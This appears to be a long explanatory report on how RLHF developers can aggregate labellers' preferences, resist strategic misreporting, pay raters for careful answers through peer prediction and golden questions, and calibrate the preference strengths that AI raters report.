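Four labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25. A fifth works for the company and cares only about praise, with a weight of 1, the largest allowed. If all five label honestly, answer 1 gets a total of 0.99 and answer 2 gets 0.1. The fifth labeller can't put more weight on praise, but can pretend to care only about bullet points. This raises answer 2's total to 0.995, so it wins. The fifth labeller gains 0.1, while the total under the labellers' true preferences falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

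In practice, the fifth labeller favours whichever answer has more bullet points. This labeller can outvote the other four here because their preferences are mild. If each of the four put a weight of 0.5 on accuracy, one labeller could not outvote them.

### What strategyproofness can cost

A method that nobody can manipulate may have to give up most of the available reward. Suppose each of five labellers has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise is worth 4.95 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1.

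Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof RLHF method can't reliably find the compromise. They turn the method into a voting rule and apply an extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind can only mix procedures that give a fixed labeller their favourite with procedures that choose between two fixed answers. When there are many possible answers, the fixed pairs almost never include the compromise, so the method usually delivers one labeller's favourite or something worse.

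With k labellers, the worst-case share of the best achievable total is therefore at most 1/k. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this bound, because it applies even when the developer knows every report exactly. The bound holds only when the list of possible answers is long, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee of about 0.66 that truthful lotteries achieve with three options.

### The pessimistic median

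To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for approximate strategyproofness and restrict the kinds of model the developer can choose from. Their method, the pessimistic median, has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's choices to estimate that labeller's weights.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks as the labeller provides more labels.
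3. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each model the developer could train by its reward under the least favourable medians in that range.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

In the bullet-point example, the median weight on bullet points is 0 whether or not the fifth labeller lies, so answer 1 wins.

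Taking a median for each feature isn't enough by itself, as the experiment with three budget projects showed. The method also assumes that the developer can set each feature independently, so that any level of accuracy can go with any level of brevity and the achievable combinations form a box. The best model then has each feature at its maximum if the median weight is positive and at its minimum if it is negative. Only the signs of the medians matter, and a labeller can't flip a sign they dislike by exaggerating, just as a critic can't move a film's median rating towards their own that way.

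The argument fails when features trade off against each other. Suppose the developer can choose only between the short and long answers above, and three labellers have these weights:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At the median weights, the short answer scores 0.55 and the long one 0.525, so the short one wins. The first labeller prefers the long one. If they pretend not to care about brevity, its median weight falls to 0.2 and the long answer wins by 0.525 to 0.45. Many such trade-offs arise with language models, since a fuller answer is usually longer.

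Even with the box, the guarantee is only approximate, because random error in the estimates, which labellers can't control, can make a small lie worthwhile. Up to a constant and a logarithmic term, the gain from lying is at most κ√(d/n). κ is large if the labeller's pairs reveal little about some combination of features that a model might produce. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound.

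The model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again leaving out constants and the coverage of the data. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labellers, so a developer with ten times as many labellers needs a hundred times as many labels from each to keep that term steady.

The first term, which comes from using medians instead of averages, is somewhat questionable. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof, the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true when weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not when they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the median weight is −0.1 and the average is 0.12, no matter how many students take part. The pessimistic median would therefore leave out the grant, just as ordinary reward learning does.

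### Menus of models

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and ask what form strategyproof rules take when labellers report their weights directly. They summarise a model by its impact, which measures how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than coin flips would. A labeller's benefit is the sum of the impacts on each feature, each multiplied by the labeller's weight for that feature. If a rule uses chance, only the average impact matters.

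They then prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other labellers' reports alone determine which average impacts are on a labeller's menu, and the labeller's own report selects their favourite from it.

One family of incentive-compatible rules takes a vote on each pair of options that the model will face. Each labeller's weights determine their vote, and extra votes never reduce an option's chance of being chosen. These rules ignore the strength of each preference, because counting it would encourage labellers to exaggerate. The simplest rule in the family follows a randomly chosen labeller on each pair. A developer can build a single model that approximates this lottery to any desired accuracy.

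In the worst case, following one labeller picked at random loses almost all the available benefit, because a large majority with a weak preference overrides a few people with a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. Some of the 2,387 people in the language model set did worse than they would have if coin flips had decided.

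Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward learning is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer. This is compatible with the Borda example because the two results assume different uses of the reward model. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the finished model chooses between pairs like those in the training data, with probabilities set by the rewards. Labellers who falsely rate the dangerous answer above the accurate one therefore get the dangerous one more often when the model chooses between those two. In the Borda example, the developer trains the model to give the single answer with the highest reward. The dangerous answer never appears, so lying does the labellers no harm. The Borda example is closer to how RLHF works, since RLHF trains models towards high-reward answers.

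Noisy labels bring back an incentive to exaggerate even in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller with a preference of 0.7 for one answer chooses it 67% of the time. The labeller would do better by always choosing it, but that hides how strong the preference is.

### Charging for influence

Payments can make truthful reporting worthwhile without discarding preference strength. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group submits its size and a complete reward model, which scores every possible answer. The scores can't be negative, and either the highest score or the sum of all scores must be 1. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from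 the starting model.

Without payments, a group whose least favourite answer has a value above 0 can always gain by reporting a lower value for it. Sun and colleagues argue that a group can usually gain by lying even when that value is already 0.

Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = others' best total without the group − others' total with the group.

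The penalty for moving away from the starting model counts towards the others' totals. After paying, a group is left with its own reward plus the others' total, minus an amount it can't affect. It therefore wants the same model the provider is trying to find, and a false report can only lead the provider away from that model.

An earlier example shows how the payments work if we treat each rater as a group of one and leave out the penalty. Two raters value option A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and a third values A at 0 and B at 0.9. B wins with a total of 1.9. The third rater pays 0.2, because without that rater A would have won, giving the other two a total of 1.2 instead of 1.0. If the first rater exaggerates by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins. The first rater gains 0.1 but pays 0.8, because the other two raters' total drops from 1.4 to 0.6.

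With common penalties, any other truthful payment can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Calculating the payment exactly requires an extra training run for each group. Stopping those runs early keeps the rule truthful, but the provider may end up paying some groups. Reusing saved versions of the main model avoids the extra runs but gives up the strict guarantee.

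Sun and colleagues tested the payments on the language model Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the payment always cancelled the gain. The scheme suits customers who pay for a shared model, but it is hard to apply to labellers whom the developer pays. It also does not address how to pay labellers for careful work.

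### Earning influence by being right

Some labellers mainly want influence or pay and don't mind what the model says. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who report a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that one of two answers is right, such as whether a road is congested. The platform averages the reports using a weight for each worker, trains the model, and later learns the truth from road sensors. It then multiplies each worker's weight by

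1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small number. This works like the quadratic score for forecasts. A worker who believes that the chance is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so honesty preserves more weight.

A less carefully designed rule can reward lying. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, the platform gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if they report it honestly, but 0.6 if they report 0.8 or more.

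Over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the average excess per round approaches zero as T grows. Taking the median doesn't achieve this, because it never shifts weight toward the most accurate worker.

The method needs a true answer to check reports against, and there is no objective measure of how much better one poem is than another. It also stops working if workers want to steer the model. A worker could report honestly for months to build up weight, then lie in the last round, when there is no future weight to lose.

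### What would a bounded strength rating change?

None of these papers tests what happens when a developer adds a bounded strength rating to its method, so the last column of the table is an inference from the proofs.

| Method | Input now | Guarantee with a bounded strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | Choices | Still none, because exaggeration pays |
| Pessimistic median | Choices | Survives exaggeration, but capping adds an error that more labels can't remove |
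| Vote on each pair | Direction of each preference | Survives only if the rule ignores the strengths |
| Payments between groups | Strengths | Holds if every value fits on the scale |
| Weights based on accuracy | Probabilities | Lost, because no true strength is available to check |

In the Pell Grant example, a scale from −1 to 1 would let 80% of students report −0.1 and the other 20% report 1, and the average would correctly favour mentioning the grant. But if everyone exaggerates to the ends of the scale, the 80% report −1 instead. The average is then −0.6, which again fails to reflect the minority's stronger preference.

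Ratings could improve the pessimistic median, because a sincere rating carries more information than a choice and could shrink the margins of error. But a labeller who triples every rating leaves the sign of every weight unchanged and gets the same model, so they have no incentive to report their true preference strengths instead.

Payments are better at encouraging honesty. Under a standard penalty, such as the one RLHF normally uses, each set of strengths leads to a different best model. If the provider knows each group's size, a group therefore does strictly worse by misstating its strengths. This is stronger than Sun and colleagues' theorem, which implies only that honesty is never worse. Capping the scale weakens the incentive to be honest. Sun and colleagues show that if the provider records values with an error of at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying. A capped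 value can be treated as such an error, which suggests that the possible gain grows with the amount the scale cuts off.

### How often do real labellers behave strategically?

There is little direct evidence that labellers lie to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who make false claims about themselves to qualify for better-paid work. Both groups misreport for their own benefit, not to change a language model's behaviour. The students in the earlier voting experiment did exaggerate heavily, but they had information and rewards that most labellers lack.

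Evidence of careless or unstable answers is much stronger than evidence of strategic ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from two RLHF datasets. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), labellers didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video about what a model could do significantly changed which of its behaviours people preferred. A strategic labeller would have noticed a swapped answer, and people who change their minds after learning something new aren't necessarily lying.

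Researchers still take the threat seriously. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labellers alongside inattentive ones, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list resistance to manipulation as an unsolved problem in the field. Manipulation would also be hard to spot. Developers can find careless labellers by showing them the same pair twice, but a labeller who always favours the answer with more bullet points would pass that test.

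## How can raters be paid for careful answers when no correct answer exists?

A labeller who earns a flat fee and doesn't care what the finished model says has no reason to read the answers closely. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) mention in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that staff at Slashdot, a news site where users earn points for rating comments, noticed users rating comments faster than anyone could have read them.

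Developers can't check preference labels against an answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so a pair usually has no true label. The quality of the finished model is also a poor measure of any one rater's work, because developers learn it late and it depends on everybody's labels. Peer prediction needs no answer key because it pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports.

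### From agreement to forecasts

Paying two raters when they agree, the obvious approach, can penalize honest raters whose opinion is in the minority. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half the products are good and half are poor. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the site pays for agreement, the disappointed buyer can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

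Miller and colleagues' method pays for a forecast instead:

1. The organiser uses past ratings to work out how likely each report from one rater is to go with each report from another.
2. When a rater reports, the organiser turns the report into a forecast of a second rater's report.
3. The organiser compares the forecast with what the second rater actually reports, and pays the first rater by a proper scoring rule.

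In the example, a bad report becomes a forecast of 54% for a good experience, and a good report becomes a forecast of 71%. Under the logarithmic score, the disappointed buyer can expect −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one. The honest report does better because it produces the forecast that the rater believes, without the rater having to calculate anything, and a proper scoring rule pays most on average for that forecast.

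The rater must trust the organiser's calculation and believe that the second rater will be honest. The rater and the organiser must also start from the same beliefs about the products (a shared prior). A rater who knows something the organiser doesn't may misreport to push the forecast closer to the truth. Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters for this knowledge separately, before they see the product.

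### A five-point example

Suppose raters compare answers A and B on a scale from 1 ("B much better") through 3 ("about the same") to 5 ("A much better"). Each mark is equally common overall, and honest raters' marks are related as follows.

| First rater's opinion | Second marks 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
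| 4 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 55% |

The organiser looks up the row for the reported mark and applies the earlier quadratic score without its constant −1. The score is twice the row's chance for the mark that occurs, minus the sum of the row's squared chances. A rater who finds A slightly better earns 0.26 on average by reporting 4, 0.20 by reporting 3 and 0.135 by reporting 5. Exaggerating "slightly better" to "much better" therefore roughly halves this rater's average score.

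### When everyone gives the same answer

That calculation holds only if the second rater is honest. If all the others mark 5 on every pair without reading, a rater does best by marking 5 too. In the row for 5, another 5 has a 55% chance, so everyone earns 2 × 0.55 − 0.38 = 0.72 per pair, more than the 0.30 that honest raters average.

This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports don't depend on the answers and no rater can gain by being the only one to read them. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that in the simplest case, with two raters, one task and two possible reports, every incentive-compatible rule that asks only for reports has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

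Experiments have produced mixed results on how often people find such equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite two from 2014. One gave strong evidence that people do find them, but in the other such equilibria were not a problem. The second experiment offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to settle on the same one.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a solution in 2013 that compares answers across tasks. Two raters earn 1 if they agree on a task they share, and lose 1 if the first rater's answer on another task matches the second rater's answer on a third. Raters who always mark 5 match in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. In the five-point example, honest raters' answers match 42% of the time on shared tasks and 20% of the time on different tasks, so they earn 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22 on average.

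With only two possible marks, raters then earn more by answering honestly than by any other joint strategy, except all swapping the two marks. With five marks, they can earn more than honest raters by exaggerating together. If they all mark 5 instead of 4 and 1 instead of 2, nobody reports "slightly better" any more, but agreement rises to 62% on shared tasks and 36% on unrelated ones, which raises their pay to 0.26.

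Shnayder and colleagues prove that the rule is safe from this when the first rater's holding one opinion makes each different mark from the second rater less likely than usual. Neighbouring marks on a scale usually go together, so the condition fails. The researchers checked it against 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

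Their own rule, Correlated Agreement, counts two marks as matching if one rater holding the first makes another rater more likely than usual to hold the second. In the example, each mark matches itself and its neighbours. Honest raters match on 82% of shared tasks and 52% of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.30, while raters who all exaggerate earn 0.26. In general, no joint strategy beats honesty, and a rater who ignores the answers earns zero on average.

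### Doing without the prior

Correlated Agreement doesn't need the full table, only which pairs of marks occur together more often than chance. The organiser can estimate this from the reports by splitting the tasks in half and scoring each half with the estimate from the other. Shnayder and colleagues' bound on the number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of marks, so it is about 16 times as high for five marks as for two.

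Another rule pays each rater according to the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures, in bits, how much one set of reports reveals about the other. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) attributes this rule to Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity to score written text, because altering a report without adding information can't increase it. A rater therefore can't earn more by merging "slightly better" with "much better".

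In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If raters predict that 10% will choose "slightly better" and 20% do, that answer scores well even though most people chose something else. People with an unusual opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so they too can expect to score best by answering honestly. Shnayder and colleagues object that forms asking for such predictions are cumbersome and that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

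The next table applies four of these rules to the five-point example. In the last column, all raters mark the longer answer "much better" without reading either.

| Average pay per pair if all raters… | are honest | exaggerate | always mark 5 | favour the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecast | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Agreement across tasks | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlated Agreement | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.50 |
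| Mutual information (bits) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.00 |

Raters who all favour the longer answer earn more than honest raters under every rule. The proofs assume that only a rater's opinion varies from task to task, but length varies too, and raters can agree on it perfectly at a glance. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and credit it to a 2016 paper by Alice Gao and others, whose remedy is to check some reports against the truth.

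### Payments for pairwise comparisons

The rules that compare answers across tasks assume that the tasks are alike and independent. Comparisons among the same set of items are not independent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this dependence to set the payment.

Suppose a rater prefers the accurate medical answer to the vague one. This is evidence that the accurate answer is good and the vague one poor. The rater should therefore expect some third answer to beat the vague one more often than it beats the accurate one. The organiser asks a second rater to compare the third answer with the vague one, and a third rater to compare it with the accurate one. Each report is +1 if the rater prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise:

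- s₁ is the first rater's report on accurate against vague.
- s₂ is the second rater's report on third against vague.
- s₃ is the third rater's report on third against accurate.

The first rater receives s₁s₂ − s₁s₃, a bonus for agreeing with the second rater and a penalty for agreeing with the third. This payment is −2, 0 or 2. If the third answer beats the vague one 60% of the time and the accurate one 40% of the time, an honest report earns 0.4 on average and a false one loses 0.4. If all three raters always choose the first answer named, they earn nothing.

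Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best strategy for a rater when the other raters are honest. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one where they reverse every answer, which pays the same. The extra comparisons multiply the workload by at most six.

To test the rule, Chen and colleagues took 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would have earned. Over 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Nobody was paid this way, so the test shows that the rule can distinguish real preferences from random clicks, but not that it makes people more careful. The researchers also chose a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the task, although they report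 that the rule still worked when they relaxed these criteria.

The rule assumes that raters have broadly similar tastes. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want stability and a low price. A buyer who wants the newest technology may gain by lying if their pay depends on the answers of two buyers who want stability and a low price. Political questions put to a language model could divide labellers in the same way.

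Their raters also care only about money and don't choose how hard to work. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a principal-agent model for RLHF, in which a developer (the principal) sets the pay and a labeller (the agent) chooses both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. They want a payment rule to have three properties:

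- "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" concerns equilibria in which raters answer without looking.
- "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" concerns honesty as a best reply to honest raters.
- "Effort Competitiveness" concerns whether effort is worth the rater's while.

Manyika and colleagues hope to prove that their proposed rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three.

### Why bounded payments weaken the incentive for effort

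Honest answering remains a rater's best strategy when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Miller and colleagues use this to reward effort, choosing a multiplier large enough to make reading worthwhile. They point out that a large enough multiplier could also outweigh a rater's outside interest in a particular result, such as wanting to give a friend's restaurant a good review.

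But real payments have limits. In the five-point example with scored forecasts, a rater who doesn't read does best by always marking 3, which scores 0.165 on average if the others are honest. Reading and reporting honestly scores 0.303, or 0.138 more. If reading a pair takes 25 cents' worth of time, each point of score must pay at least $0.25/0.138, or about $1.81, to make reading worthwhile.

Scores in the example run from −0.28 to 0.72. Few contractors would accept a job where they could owe money, so the organiser has to add a constant that raises the lowest payment to zero. A careful rater then earns $1.06 per pair on average, but a rater who marks 3 without reading still earns 81 cents, so most of the money doesn't reward effort. If the developer can pay at most $1 per pair, reading adds only 14 cents, and a rater who cares only about money won't read.

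Miller and colleagues compare the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scoring rules, each set to induce the same effort, for raters whose opinions follow a bell curve. Payments vary least under the logarithmic rule, but it has no lowest payment, so it is unsuitable for a developer with a fixed limit.

When the truth later becomes known, a different rule gives a stronger incentive for the same budget. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the V-shaped rule, which earlier work found to give the strongest incentive when raters choose between effort and no effort. Its payment depends on the truth and on whether the report is above or below the starting belief, but not on how far. Suppose the starting belief is 50% and reading moves it to either 30% or 70%. With payments between 0 and 1, the V-shaped rule pays 0.7 on average for reading and 0.5 for not reading,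 a gain of 0.2. A quadratic rule with the same payment limits pays 0.79 and 0.75, a gain of only 0.04.

The V-shaped rule gives raters a stronger incentive to read, but a rater who believes 70% earns the same by reporting 51%, 70% or 100%. A developer with a tight limit on payments may therefore have to choose between giving raters a strong reason to read and giving them a reason to report exact numbers.

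### Hidden test questions

A simpler method is to mix in a few questions whose answers the developer already knows. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a company that can check only a limited number of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if they pass a statistical test. Their theory implies that these hidden "golden questions" should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones.

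Suppose a developer hides ten such questions among 200 pairs and pays a bonus to anyone who picks the better answer on at least eight of them. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, and someone who clicks at random has a 5% chance. If careful reading costs the rater 25 cents per pair, or $50 in total, a bonus of about $54 makes it worthwhile. Paying $1.06 for each of the 200 pairs, as in the previous example, would cost about $211.

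The calculation also shows why Liu and colleagues' two conditions matter. If the hidden questions were so debatable that careful raters agreed with the key only 70% of the time, those raters would pass 38% of the time. Raters who could recognise the hidden questions would read those ten pairs and click through the other 190.

In experiments that gave annotators an incentive to answer well, Liu and colleagues found that golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks did. In these checks, which are common in surveys, people must pick a particular answer to prove they are reading.

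Hidden questions are probably the better starting point for most developers. They are easy to explain, and raters can't pass them by agreeing to favour longer answers if the developer includes pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. With peer prediction, raters have to trust a formula that few of them could check. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives of any kind often impractical in real applications.

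### Do these payments reward strength or agreement?

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other pulls their reports towards what most raters say. Scored forecasts, Correlated Agreement and Prelec's method can remove that pull, as the example of the disappointed buyer shows. But all three pay raters for an opinion only if it helps to predict other people's reports.

A rater's choice between "slightly better" and "much better" may reflect a dislike of long sentences that no other rater shares. Both marks then lead to the same forecast of what others will say, so the payment gives the rater no reason to choose the right one. Shnayder and colleagues' model combines such marks into one.

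Correlated Agreement can fail to separate "slightly better" from "much better" even when raters share the distinction. This happens on a four-point scale without a tie if preferring A by any amount makes both "A" marks more likely and both "B" marks less likely. "Slightly better" and "much better" then match exactly the same marks, so they always earn the same payment. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the condition for avoiding this, which is that no two marks have the same pattern of matches. About half of the 104 course questions failed it. Shnayder and colleagues prove that in such cases, no rule of this type that uses only which marks go together can make honesty strictly better than every other strategy.

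In the five-point example, the marks have different patterns, because "slightly better" occurs with "about the same" and "much better" doesn't. But a rater who reports every slight preference as a strong one, while the others report honestly, earns 0.28 instead of 0.30. The payment gives this rater a good reason to find out which answer is better, but only 7% of it depends on getting the strength right.

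Under the bonus-penalty payment for comparisons, raters report only +1 or −1, which doesn't show how strong their preference is. A rater with a stronger preference may expect to earn more, because the third answer is then more likely to beat the vague one and lose to the accurate one, but the report is the same. Hidden questions have a similar limit, since the pairs with the most certain answers tend to be those with large differences. If the correct answer to every hidden question is "much better", raters may learn that it is safe to choose the top mark.

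A developer could test raters' strength ratings by planting two pairs with known flaws, a spelling slip in one and dangerous advice in the other, and checking that each rater marks the second difference as larger. This would catch raters who give every pair the top mark. Passing would show that a rater put the two differences in the right order, but not that the distance between the marks is right.

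The peer payments described here don't set that distance either. They depend on which marks occur together, so a developer could count "much better" as 2 points or 20 without changing what anyone earns.

Miller and colleagues come closest to the problem when they ask whether raters with detailed opinions will choose the nearest mark on a coarse scale. They prove that this can work if there are only two types of product, good and bad, and leave open whether it works with more. The marks in their construction divide the probability that the product is good into equal steps, which need not be equal steps in the experience itself. In one example, experiences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to probabilities of 20%, 30% and 35%, so the first 0.1 improvement in experience raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second raises it by 5.

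The top mark on such a scale means the rater is nearly certain which answer is better, not that it is much better, so a spelling slip could again count as much as dangerous medical advice.

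## Are the strengths that AI raters report calibrated, and do incentives work on them?

An AI rater doesn't get tired or earn a wage, so there is no obvious reason that payments designed for contractors would influence it. Developers can also read the probabilities behind its answer, which they can't do with a human rater.

### Ways to read a strength from a model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Developers can therefore get a preference strength from an AI rater in several ways.

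The simplest is a written score. The developer asks for a mark from 1 to 5 and takes whichever number the model writes.

A developer can also average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability of its token. Suppose an AI rater gives the accurate medical answer a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and the vague answer a 95% chance of a 4 and a 5% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and 4.05.

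Another way to measure the strength of a model's preference is to show it two answers, A and B, and read the probability that it picks A. Many models favour an answer because of its position, so the developer asks again with the order swapped and averages the two probabilities. If a model picks the accurate answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 77.5%. A model that always picks the first answer averages 50%.

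Finally, the developer can ask the same question many times and average the scores or count the choices. This takes more compute, but it also works when the model reasons before it answers, since its reasoning may differ between runs.

It also matters whether an AI rater explains its reasoning before or after it gives a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which examines AI raters that grade code, warns that a model asked for the score first picks a number and then justifies it. In one of the paper's cases, an AI rater gave 4 out of 5 to code that a human expert rated 2.

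### Scores bunch near the top

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the scores that AI raters write separate good answers from worse ones. Twelve AI raters scored answers to 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They scored every answer on its own, ten times. Even the most consistent raters gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time.

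The scores were also high, with two of the largest raters giving even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the raters used so little of the scale, the two answers to a prompt often tied. The table compares two raters' scores with the preferences of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| AI rater and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower |
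|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer scale halved InternLM's ties but mostly replaced them with guesses. When its two scores on the ten-point scale differed, its preference matched GPT-4's only 52% of the time.

Averaging over the score tokens gives the same result every time and rarely produces an exact tie. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, it picked the preferred answer at least as often as written ten-point scores did in most cases, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. For strong models, the averages correlated at nearly 0.6 with ratings by people or GPT-4.

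The researchers also asked the model whether an answer was good and read the probability of "yes". This worked well for choosing between two answers but poorly as a score, because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For models whose token probabilities were misleading, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts quality from the model's internal activity.

None of these methods guarantees calibrated strengths. An average of 4.45 may mean that the answer falls between two marks, or that the model is unsure which mark to write. Averaging also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. And since the average can't exceed 5, a very good answer and an exceptional one may both score just below 5.

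An AI rater's probability of choosing A over B has the same weakness as human raters' choice frequencies, since it can be as high when B has a spelling slip as when B gives dangerous advice.

### Repairing the scores

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) corrects an AI rater's scores with a small sample of human ratings. The method replaces each AI score with the score at the same percentile of the human ratings.

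Suppose an AI rater scores 10% of answers 3, 50% of them 4 and 40% of them 5. People score the same answers from 1 to 5 in shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. Then 60% of the AI rater's scores are 4 or lower, and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, so every 4 becomes a 3. In the same way, every 3 becomes a 1 and every 5 stays a 5.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods on five datasets, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as raters. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores, and quantile matching ranked first overall. But the corrections didn't improve the order of the answers. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after. Quantile matching also can't separate tied answers when it starts from written scores, because it replaces every 5 with the same value.

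Quantile matching changes the sizes of the reported gaps but doesn't calibrate them to the strength of the preference. At best, it makes the AI rater's marks resemble human marks, which may not be calibrated either.

Other repairs target the probability that a judgment is correct. SCOPE, a method by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), lets an AI rater abstain. It presents each pair in both orders, averages the rater's probability of choosing A, and accepts the judgment only if the average is far enough from 50%. The developer sets a maximum error rate and uses pairs with known human preferences to find a suitable cut-off.

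When setting the cut-off for a 10% error limit, SCOPE allows at most 19 errors in 200 accepted judgments, rather than the 20 an ordinary count would allow. It leaves room for one more error because the developer doesn't know the correct answer for the next pair. In Badshah and colleagues' experiments with a 10% limit, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler methods with the same limit. The guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit holds on average, provided that new pairs resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

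This controls how often the accepted judgments are wrong, but it does not measure the strength of the preference. If a reward model were trained only on accepted pairs, its training data would also include few of the pairs that the rater finds difficult.

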